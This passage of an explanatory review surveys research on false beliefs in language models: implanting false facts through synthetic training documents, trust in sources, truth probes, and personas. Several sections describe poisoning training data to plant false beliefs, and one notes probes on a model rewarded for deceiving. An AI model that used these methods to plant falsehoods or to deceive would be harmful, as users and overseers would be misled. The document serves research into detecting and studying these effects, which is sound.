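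The training passed all three tests for most claims. Models used the false claims in practical tasks and often argued that Claude was mistaken. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason before answering, sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

Putting the claim in the prompt instead had a weaker effect. The model used the claim in other tasks but often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists strengthens the effect, but not enough to withstand repeated objections.

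The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, which Slocum and colleagues call egregious. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the cube when solving physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that made the same claim, it correctly identified the cube as an error. The higher the probability the original model had assigned to a false claim, the more successfully the researchers could implant it. This suggests that what a model has already learned gives it some protection against false claims, at least where many other facts depend on the true answer.

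Even successfully implanted claims may not be quite like ordinary knowledge. The standard truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell false implanted claims from true ones. It detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

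*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model trained this way is playing a role, or holds the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this doubt by comparing such a model with an ordinary one told to pretend that a claim was true. The ordinary model did well on simple questions, but when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, it gave up the claim much more readily than the trained model did. In the gravity example, however, the belief does seem to depend on context.

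### Names, records and warnings

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who the documents cited in support of the false claim. They wrote versions citing well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody in particular, and the model absorbed the claim about equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

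Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did learn more from the better source, but its training text showed how reliable each tag was, since other passages either fitted or contradicted the tagged definitions. Nothing in Slocum's documents showed that claims from famous institutions held up better than other claims. Any preference for those institutions had to come from pretraining, where famous names also turn up in hoaxes, novels and advertisements.

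The number of documents matters too. Suppose that each document were only 1% more probable if the claim were true. If all 40,000 were independent, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by

$$1.01^{40{,}000}\approx 10^{173}$$

After that, whether professors wrote the documents would hardly matter. In fact, a single program had written them all from the same description, so they should have counted as roughly one source. Ordinary training does not automatically correct for this shared origin.

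The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent. A model can learn to discount a source whose mistakes show up elsewhere in its training text, but attributing a claim to a prestigious source has little effect when thousands of documents repeat the claim and none dispute it. Neither study shows what happens in pretraining, where the same sources are right about some things and wrong about others, and often contradict each other.

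Warnings can also have little effect. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes experiments in which researchers trained models on documents that made false claims but also stated that the claims were false. The models absorbed the claims even when the documents repeated the warning many times or were presented as fiction or as pages from a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. When asked about a race between Sheeran and a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief across six claims to an average of 39.9%.

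The form of the warning may make a difference. On the online forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan described informal experiments in which a plain statement that the document was false did little to reduce models' belief in it. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert who denied the claim, lowered belief significantly. The user guesses that models respond better to warnings that resemble those in ordinary text. Ordinary text includes novels with named authors and experts who dispute claims, but few web pages open by saying that everything below is false.

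### From false answers to bad decisions

A model may repeat a false claim without acting on it, or the reverse. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested both possibilities with a game called Guess the Capital. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on true statements of the same form.

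In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cards. It then picks the card that best fits the answers. The groups overlap so that one wrong answer can't change the result.

When asked directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led the program to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of cases. That rate was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than for the models trained on true statements.

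The game's design explains part of the gap, since it takes several wrong answers to produce a wrong result. But even on a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side in only 42.4% of games, compared with about 28% for the truthfully trained copies. This suggests that the model had learned the sentence about France much better than it had learned to use it in the game.

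Variety in the training text probably matters here. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it much less in other reasoning. Berglund and colleagues found something similar in 2023. After training on 300 copies of a description saying, for example, that a certain chatbot answers in German, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different wordings, it did so 17% of the time.

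Tian and Rizoiu also found damage that direct questions did not reveal. In a version with 500 statements for each country, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases included 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the larger model. The false statements had weakened the models' preference for the true capital without reversing it. Training on false statements also caused other mistakes. Google's Gemma-2-9B picked the right card in 61.7% of games instead of 88.1%, and most of the additional errors were cities that had never been presented as the capital.

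Correcting the falsehood did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, and then on the true statements. Afterwards the models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they answered the yes-or-no questions almost at random, and the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models without the false training scored 88.4% after the same training on true statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction restored most of the ability. The severe result comes from three runs of one model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

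Their other study used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages containing the false claim, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

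In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, and one said there had been 13 arrests. A fact-checker who searched for "183" would have missed eight of the 15.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but referred to "arrests for arson", the model asserted such arrests in 58.3% of its answers. It never did so when passages gave the number as 183 but kept the police's wording about charges. The false story came from how the posts described the events, not from the number they gave.

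### When a weaker source says it twice

The false text discussed so far was in the training data. Models also read documents in a prompt, for instance when a chatbot searches the web, and there they could in principle compare the sources directly.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or event. They invented the sources as well, so that no model could have learned about them in pretraining. They first recorded the probability each model gave each answer when the tables had no source, then added the sources and measured the change.

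The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most seldom chose "Can't be answered" when given that option, although the tables alone couldn't settle the question.

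Repetition overturned the preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from the same social media user. All 13 models favoured the social media user, although the second table added no information. The repetition changed the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. When the two identical tables came from different users, the change was about 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the change was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government, so repeating the text mattered more than adding a source.

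Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small model to give the same answers with and without the repeated table, and also telling it to consider the sources. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. They don't know whether the method works on realistic web pages, where repeated claims rarely have identical wording.

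Real news websites are harder to tell apart than a government agency and an anonymous user. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news website had given a different figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and the website was one of 132 real ones that varied in reliability and popularity.

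Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance at giving more weight to reliable sites. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. They changed their answers by about the same amount whether the new figure was closer to the truth or further from it. Newer and larger models were better at recognising good figures but no better at recognising good sources. Simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the site before answering.

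A model may be swayed by a source even when told explicitly that the source is worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes tests in which two models answered four-option multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. Both models moved towards that choice when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing and gives the choice a likelihood ratio of 1. They also did so when it was 0%, which means the choice is certainly wrong.

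### Knowing better without acting on it

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found in *The SMeL Test* that telling good sources from bad ones isn't the main problem for models. Their test of media literacy uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitates a particular source and has a label naming that source. The sources range from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction website and anonymous conspiracy theorists.

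The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a single relevant document from an untrustworthy source and should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document disagree, and the model should follow the reliable one. In the third, it must write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document. Every prompt includes an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sources for three models of the time.

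| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to rely on a single untrustworthy source | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Follow the reliable source when two disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep the unreliable source out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When asked, all of the models could identify the better sources. o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, nearly always followed the better source when it had two, but it used a bad source almost every time it had nothing else. Gemini once rated a Reuters article as more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know" because the two disagreed. While planning a summary, Gemini labelled a piece of fan fiction as creative writing, but then included in the summary a grant programme that existed only in the story.

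These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but Ashkinaze found no improvement in how much weight newer models gave to sources. The documents are also artificial, although the models made similar or more frequent mistakes on pairs of real news articles to which Ahdritz and Kleiman had added contradictory details.

Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the weakness partly to pretraining. Developers usually train a model on documents from many sources without labeling the source of each, so the model has to infer it from style. Training also rarely presents two documents on the same subject side by side, which makes contradictions harder to detect.

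### Labelling the sources

An obvious remedy is to include the source in the training text. In the earlier drug example, if every passage were labeled as a tester's or an advertiser's, a model could learn how often each group praises a useless drug. A user could then ask the model what a tester would say.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper, tested putting each document's web address in front of its text during training. The researchers left the addresses out towards the end so that the models would also work without them. These models performed as well as models trained without addresses, with up to 33% less training. Adding a suitable address to the prompt also improved some results and reduced harmful output. The researchers did not study whether these benefits survive post-training.

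Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial languages in which models trained with labels did worse on short prompts and better on long ones. Models that had labels to rely on were worse at working out from a few words what kind of text they were reading. This could be a problem for chatbots, since people often ask short questions and don't say what kind of source they want.

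In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give the clearest evidence of what labels add. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, one with labels for the web address, country and continent and one without. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and counted how often a model's preferred answer changed correctly when the country in the prompt changed. Both models in each pair saw the country in the prompt, so any difference between them had to come from the labels in pretraining.

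The labels raised the rate of correct switching from 6.04% to 7.78% at one billion parameters and from 21.36% to 24.13% at three billion. Increasing the model's size raised the rate far more. American and Australian articles can each be right about their own country's census, so the experiment shows that a model can learn which answer belongs with which source, but it does not show that a model can learn which source to believe.

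That also requires the training text to contain evidence of who was right, as it did in Krasheninnikov's first stage. A model trained on labelled text from 1950 would have learned that biology textbooks put the number of human chromosomes, wrongly, at 48, and the rest of its training text would have confirmed that biology textbooks are reliable.

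## Do models represent truth internally?

The training loss does not depend on whether a text is true. A network might still lower its loss by tracking truth, because people who have written a falsehood are more likely to write another. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

### Two capitals and an unreliable writer

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested this idea on artificial text. Each sequence makes two claims, for instance "France Paris Peru Lima". In most sequences both claims are correct, and in the rest both answers are random. So whether the claim about France is correct is a clue to whether the one about Peru will be.

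Suppose there are 100 cities to choose from, 80% of sequences are correct, and a model that has memorised every capital has to predict the last word. If it ignores the city listed for France, its best prediction gives Lima 80.2% and every other city 0.2%, for an average loss of 1.41. If it uses that city, it can give Lima 99.8% after "France Paris" but only 1% after "France Oslo", because every city is then equally likely. This lowers its average loss to 0.93.

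With more cities to choose from, the saving gets closer to

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of correct sequences. This comes to 0.50 in the example. It is largest, at 0.69, when half the sequences are correct, and it is only 0.06 when 99% are. If every sequence were correct the saving would be zero, so a library without errors would give a model no reason of this kind to keep track of truth.

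Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences correct. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, but they still predicted the correct second answer after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, they began to give that correct answer a lower probability. At roughly the same time, a simple classifier could first tell true sequences from false ones using the networks' activations, the numbers they compute for each token. This happened later when 99.9% of sequences were correct, and never when all of them were.

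In the simplest version, the network looks up the answer it has stored for France and subtracts the answer in the text. The two largely cancel out if they match, but both remain if they don't, so the resulting numbers are larger overall. A standard step in the network then rescales these numbers to a fixed overall size, which makes the next prediction more confident after a match than after a mismatch.

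Ravfogel and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in real models, which are more complicated. Llama 3 8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual sentence correctly when two false sentences came before it than when two true ones did. They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during pretraining. Its recall of facts improved quickly and then levelled off, while the signal separating true contexts from false ones kept growing. That signal built up over many layers, and the rescaling step did not seem to create it, so the model probably computes it another way.

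Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would add to the count.

The toy model also defines truth narrowly, since the correct answer is just the one that usually follows the subject. The networks learned to detect disagreement with most of their training text. If a network learned biology this way from books printed in 1950, when the accepted number of human chromosomes was 48, "Humans have 46 chromosomes" would produce the same signal as "The capital of France is Oslo".

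### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for such signals in large models with truth probes, which they build in four steps.

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Baghdad is in China".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually those for the last word or the full stop. Each statement becomes a list of several thousand numbers.
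3. They train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and calls the statement true if the total is high enough.
4. They test it on statements about other topics or with a different structure.

Researchers prefer a linear classifier because it is too simple to work out much for itself. If it succeeds, the model must already have computed most of what separates the two groups. The easiest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

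$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result is often called a truth direction because moving a statement's activations along it makes the classifier more likely to label the statement true.

Early probes had trouble with the fourth step. Levinstein and Herrmann tested one designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and found that it failed to generalise to statements containing the word "not". The table shows how this can happen.

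| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | No |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could learn either column. If it learned the right-hand column, it would get every negated statement wrong.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by making sets of simple statements and their opposites, which they used with three of Meta's Llama 2 models. Adding negated statements to the training set helped the probes classify other negated statements. More surprisingly, in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.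 It is hard to see what the two kinds of statement have in common besides being true or false.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was roughly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were roughly aligned. This suggests that larger models develop a more general representation of truth, although three models from one family are limited evidence.

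### Is it only likelihood?

A probe might be detecting whether a sentence is probable rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark could test this because negation often makes the false sentence the more probable one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones.

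They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, using passages whose last token was either the model's most likely prediction or its hundredth most likely. These probes distinguished true from false statements well on plain Spanish translations, where true statements are also the probable ones, but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict. So the models' activations contain something related to truth that isn't just likelihood.

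Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use this information. They added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model labelled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it was about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish translations. Subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements, to make the model label them false, scored 0.97.

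However, a direction found from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, but they point out that truth and probability are strongly correlated in these translations. The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but the negated statements are better evidence of what the direction represents.

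### Searching without labels

All of this requires someone to label the statements, which is a problem if people can't tell which ones are true or share the same misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

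They wrote out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. They then subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't just learn to recognise these words. The probe turns the remaining numbers into a probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability $p^-$ that the "No" version is. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

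$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt containing wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's. Burns and colleagues hoped to show that the model represented the correct answer even when it output a wrong one, but they acknowledge that correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect, so the prompt may simply have interfered with the model's ability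 to answer.

Swapping true and false throughout does not change the loss. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, though they also describe how statements joined with "and" could in principle show which of the probe's answers means "true".

A more serious problem is that properties other than truth can satisfy the loss. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version a probability of 0 when the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse otherwise. Its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, but it has learned nothing about what is true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) makes this objection. After the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining property in the activations may not be the model's knowledge.

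Burns and colleagues had some evidence against this. A probe trained only on whether Amazon reviews were positive averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, which is hard to explain if it had learned a quirk of the reviews. But a probe that had learned a property found in every kind of text, such as what a typical writer would say next, could transfer just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a further normalisation to remove unwanted properties. This may make knowledge easier to find, but the loss doesn't guarantee that what is left is knowledge.

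### Cities that don't exist

Most probes divide statements into true and false, but a model may have no information either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with invented names. A model has no basis for judging "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" or its negation, so a probe should give both a low probability. Burns's loss discourages this. If the probe gave each statement 0.1, the loss would be 0.65, far more than for a confident guess in either direction.

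A researcher can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but the model's training data may never have mentioned Bissau. A probe trained on that label may partly learn how the researcher sorts statements rather than what the model represents as true. A probe score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because the model might be uncertain or the probe might be bad.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to reading only the last token. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", and the signal may not last until the full stop. They trained separate probes for true, false and neither, each of which learned which tokens were informative, and then combined the probes.

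Tests on 16 open models showed that the models represent truth and falsehood, but not as exact opposites, and that they have a third signal for statements with no known answer. Common probes often failed to find a direction that transferred reliably, and in some settings they did worse than just asking the model.

The third signal is less clear than it looks, because the examples of "neither" contain made-up words. A probe could be detecting that a word like "Staakess" is unfamiliar. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as detecting that the evidence is balanced. A contested claim about a familiar subject would be a harder test. Still, the objection to forcing every statement into one of two groups seems right, especially if the aim is to detect when a model is making something up.

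### One direction or many?

If a model had a single internal marker for truth, a probe for it should work on any topic. Research since 2025 suggests that models don't represent truth so simply. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a probe trained on one task is of little use on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the truth direction depended on the layer and on whether the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. When a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, probes could drop to chance, even though the facts were familiar.

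*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with the earlier ones. It finds that some directions work across many domains and others in only one or a few. Probes trained on one domain transferred well to most others but failed on lies that tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so a shared direction apparently existed even where single-domain probes missed it. The narrower directions were more effective at changing what the model said. Post-training moved the model's representations of flattering lies further from those of other falsehoods, so a probe that works on a base model may not work on the assistant built from it.

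Probes may also depend on familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests whether probes still separate true statements from false ones as the statements become less like pretraining text. According to its subtitle, the representations that these probes read "rely on superficial resemblance". On this evidence, a probe trained only on short statements about cities shouldn't be used to check a scientific argument.

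### What is true and what sounds true

A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. This is true but sounds false, so it is a good test of whether a model tracks truth or plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used claims like this to test OLMo3, an open family of models whose developers publish copies saved throughout pretraining. Each prompt began with correctly labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to label surprising truths and common misconceptions.

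During pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Other tests showed similar swings. In one, the answers to the example subtraction problems were 1, 2, 3, and the largest model could either solve the next problem or continue the pattern with 4. It answered correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion.

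Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so badly formatted replies aren't the cause. A single extra training step also hardly changed the results. They suspect that general mechanisms compete with shallower ones for space in the network, and that the most recent training data affects which of them dominates.

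These tests measure only the model's answers, so they don't show that its internal representation of truth appeared and disappeared. The task was ambiguous, because the obvious examples fit both "say whether this is true" and "say whether this sounds true". A model could represent both properties throughout and change its guess about which one to report.

Truth probes have the same problem. Researchers usually train them on simple, uncontroversial statements, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements can't distinguish what is true from what is widely believed. The standard probe classified most of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also notes that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

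A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates one set of true statements from one set of false ones. If the probe also works on new topics and negated sentences, that rules out some simpler explanations, and a successful intervention shows that the information affects the model's answers. But if most writers get the test statements right, no accuracy score can show whether the probe detects that a statement is true or that writers commonly assert it. To find out, researchers would need claims that most of the training text is wrong about, and evidence such as a measurement to establish the right answer.

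A failed probe is also hard to interpret. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe trained on those cases may learn to detect either. If it has learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, it will be wrong whenever the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found something like this in a game that rewarded a model for deception. Probes trained only on the model's truthful answers identified the truth in the middle layers but gave the reverse in later ones. The paper recommends training on deceptive answers too, where labelled ones exist, before concluding that the model has lost track of the truth.

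### Can a model represent a proposition?

Some philosophers doubt that anything in a language model could be true or false. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Jakub Mácha argues that models represent the meanings of tokens, whereas truth belongs to propositions, or claims. The claim "Paris is in Peru" is false, for example, but the word "Paris" alone is neither true nor false. He distinguishes this from the problem of unreliable training text. Even a model trained only on true sentences could recombine their words into a false one, and he thinks this explains why models invent facts.

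Mácha holds that a proposition must be a separate unit with a truth value or a probability of being true. We must be able to find and change it independently of other propositions, and it must have some link to a state of affairs that can be checked. He argues that current models don't meet these conditions, and cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had given the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". Afterwards, the model was less likely to say that the capital of Russia was Moscow.

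This shows that the facts models store are entangled, but not that models fail to represent them. People's memories also interfere with one another. Mácha grants that models represent simple propositions, though spread over a vast number of vectors, so much of the disagreement is about whether each proposition needs its own location.

There is also evidence that models process sentences as wholes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing only the activations around the end of the sentence pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Neither "Chicago" nor "Canada" is false alone, so those activations seem to contain information about the two together. Mácha says that the middle layers, where others have looked for propositions, take shape during post-training.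 But in Pythia, the signal for truth grew during pretraining.

Mácha's requirement of a link to the facts is harder to meet. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha criticises, suggests that predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world, and that post-training rewards true answers, though imperfectly. Mácha replies that the most probable statement can differ from the true one. He is right about this, as the toy network illustrates, since its signal for truth depended entirely on which answer was common in its training text.

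Mácha goes too far when he adds that models say so many false things that nobody could interpret them as having beliefs. He relies on Donald Davidson, who held that we can only understand a speaker if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. Chalmers points out that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Mácha replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, while a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. But a model could use the same process for both and still represent the difference, and the negated statements suggest that models do represent some of it.

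In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to stand for things, without solving it. In their account, people reach claims about the world by consulting and interpreting content that is already grounded, whereas a model reaches them through its training and a prompt. If so, a model might get its connection to the facts from writers who had checked them, much as a student learns about Mercury from a book.

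## Does a model's representation of truth change when it plays a character?

A model trained on web text has to continue an astronomer's lecture and a flat-Earther's blog post equally well. It could do this with a single representation of the world and a record of what each kind of speaker gets wrong. Or it could have a separate representation of the world for each kind of speaker, in which case a truth probe may detect only what the current speaker would accept.

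One account shared by all speakers takes up much less room than a separate account for each kind of speaker. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of speaker and a million claims, and each kind disagrees with the majority on 1% of the claims. Separate accounts would need a billion entries, while a shared account with a list of exceptions for each kind of speaker would need 11 million. But sharing saves the most space on claims that most speakers agree on, whether or not those claims are true.

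### Guessing the author

Models never observe what writers believe or want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models can still infer it, because a writer's beliefs affect what they write next.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of claims, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten claims by one unnamed author. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them. A linear classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's activations at the fifth claim.

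No reader could do much better than that. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author's first five claims all come from the same set one time in 16, and the article then looks like an A-type or B-type one. Since a third of the articles have O-type authors, even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time. Andreas could also control the network through these activations. When he started it from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type claims 89% of the time.

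He concludes that if a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. Only the authors it is modelling in a given context have beliefs. This is clearly right about the encyclopedia, where only the authors' opinions affected what they wrote, but real writers also report what happened when they tested their opinions.

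### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot's prompt as the opening of a script, which the model continues as the character described there might. The paper compares this to improvised theatre because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person picks an object at the start, but a model only gives answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

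On this account the model has no beliefs of its own, so it can't literally lie or make an honest mistake, but it can play a character who does. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish these cases from making things up by how the model's answers vary. When a model is making something up, its answers change from one attempt to the next. A model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup will consistently name France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one buyer, but it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to one who knows only the age.

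The France example shows that characters draw on information stored in the model's weights. Even if only characters have beliefs, they could all be using the same stored facts.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who are at Anthropic, distinguish the author of a story from its characters. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know that this is false or may believe it too. They think the assistant people talk to is also a character, which post-training selects and refines, and that the underlying model corresponds to the author. When an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", they think the mistake probably comes from the underlying model, which doesn't have the right count either. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and say it is unclear how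 much post-training changes their account.

### A truthful persona

If models keep track of types of author, they might learn about truth by grouping those who tend to be right. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful writers on different subjects have enough in common, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts, for a model to treat them as one persona. A model could then answer truthfully about medicine by using the persona it learned from truthful writers on geography.

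To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On 164 other questions, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the training answers contained no facts that would help answer them. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise the rate, so the gain did not come from learning the question format.

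The model may simply have learned to answer "no", however. Joshi and colleagues note that this is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, where many questions contain a false assumption. When they used a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. This is better evidence that training can bring out an untruthful persona than that it can bring out a truthful one.

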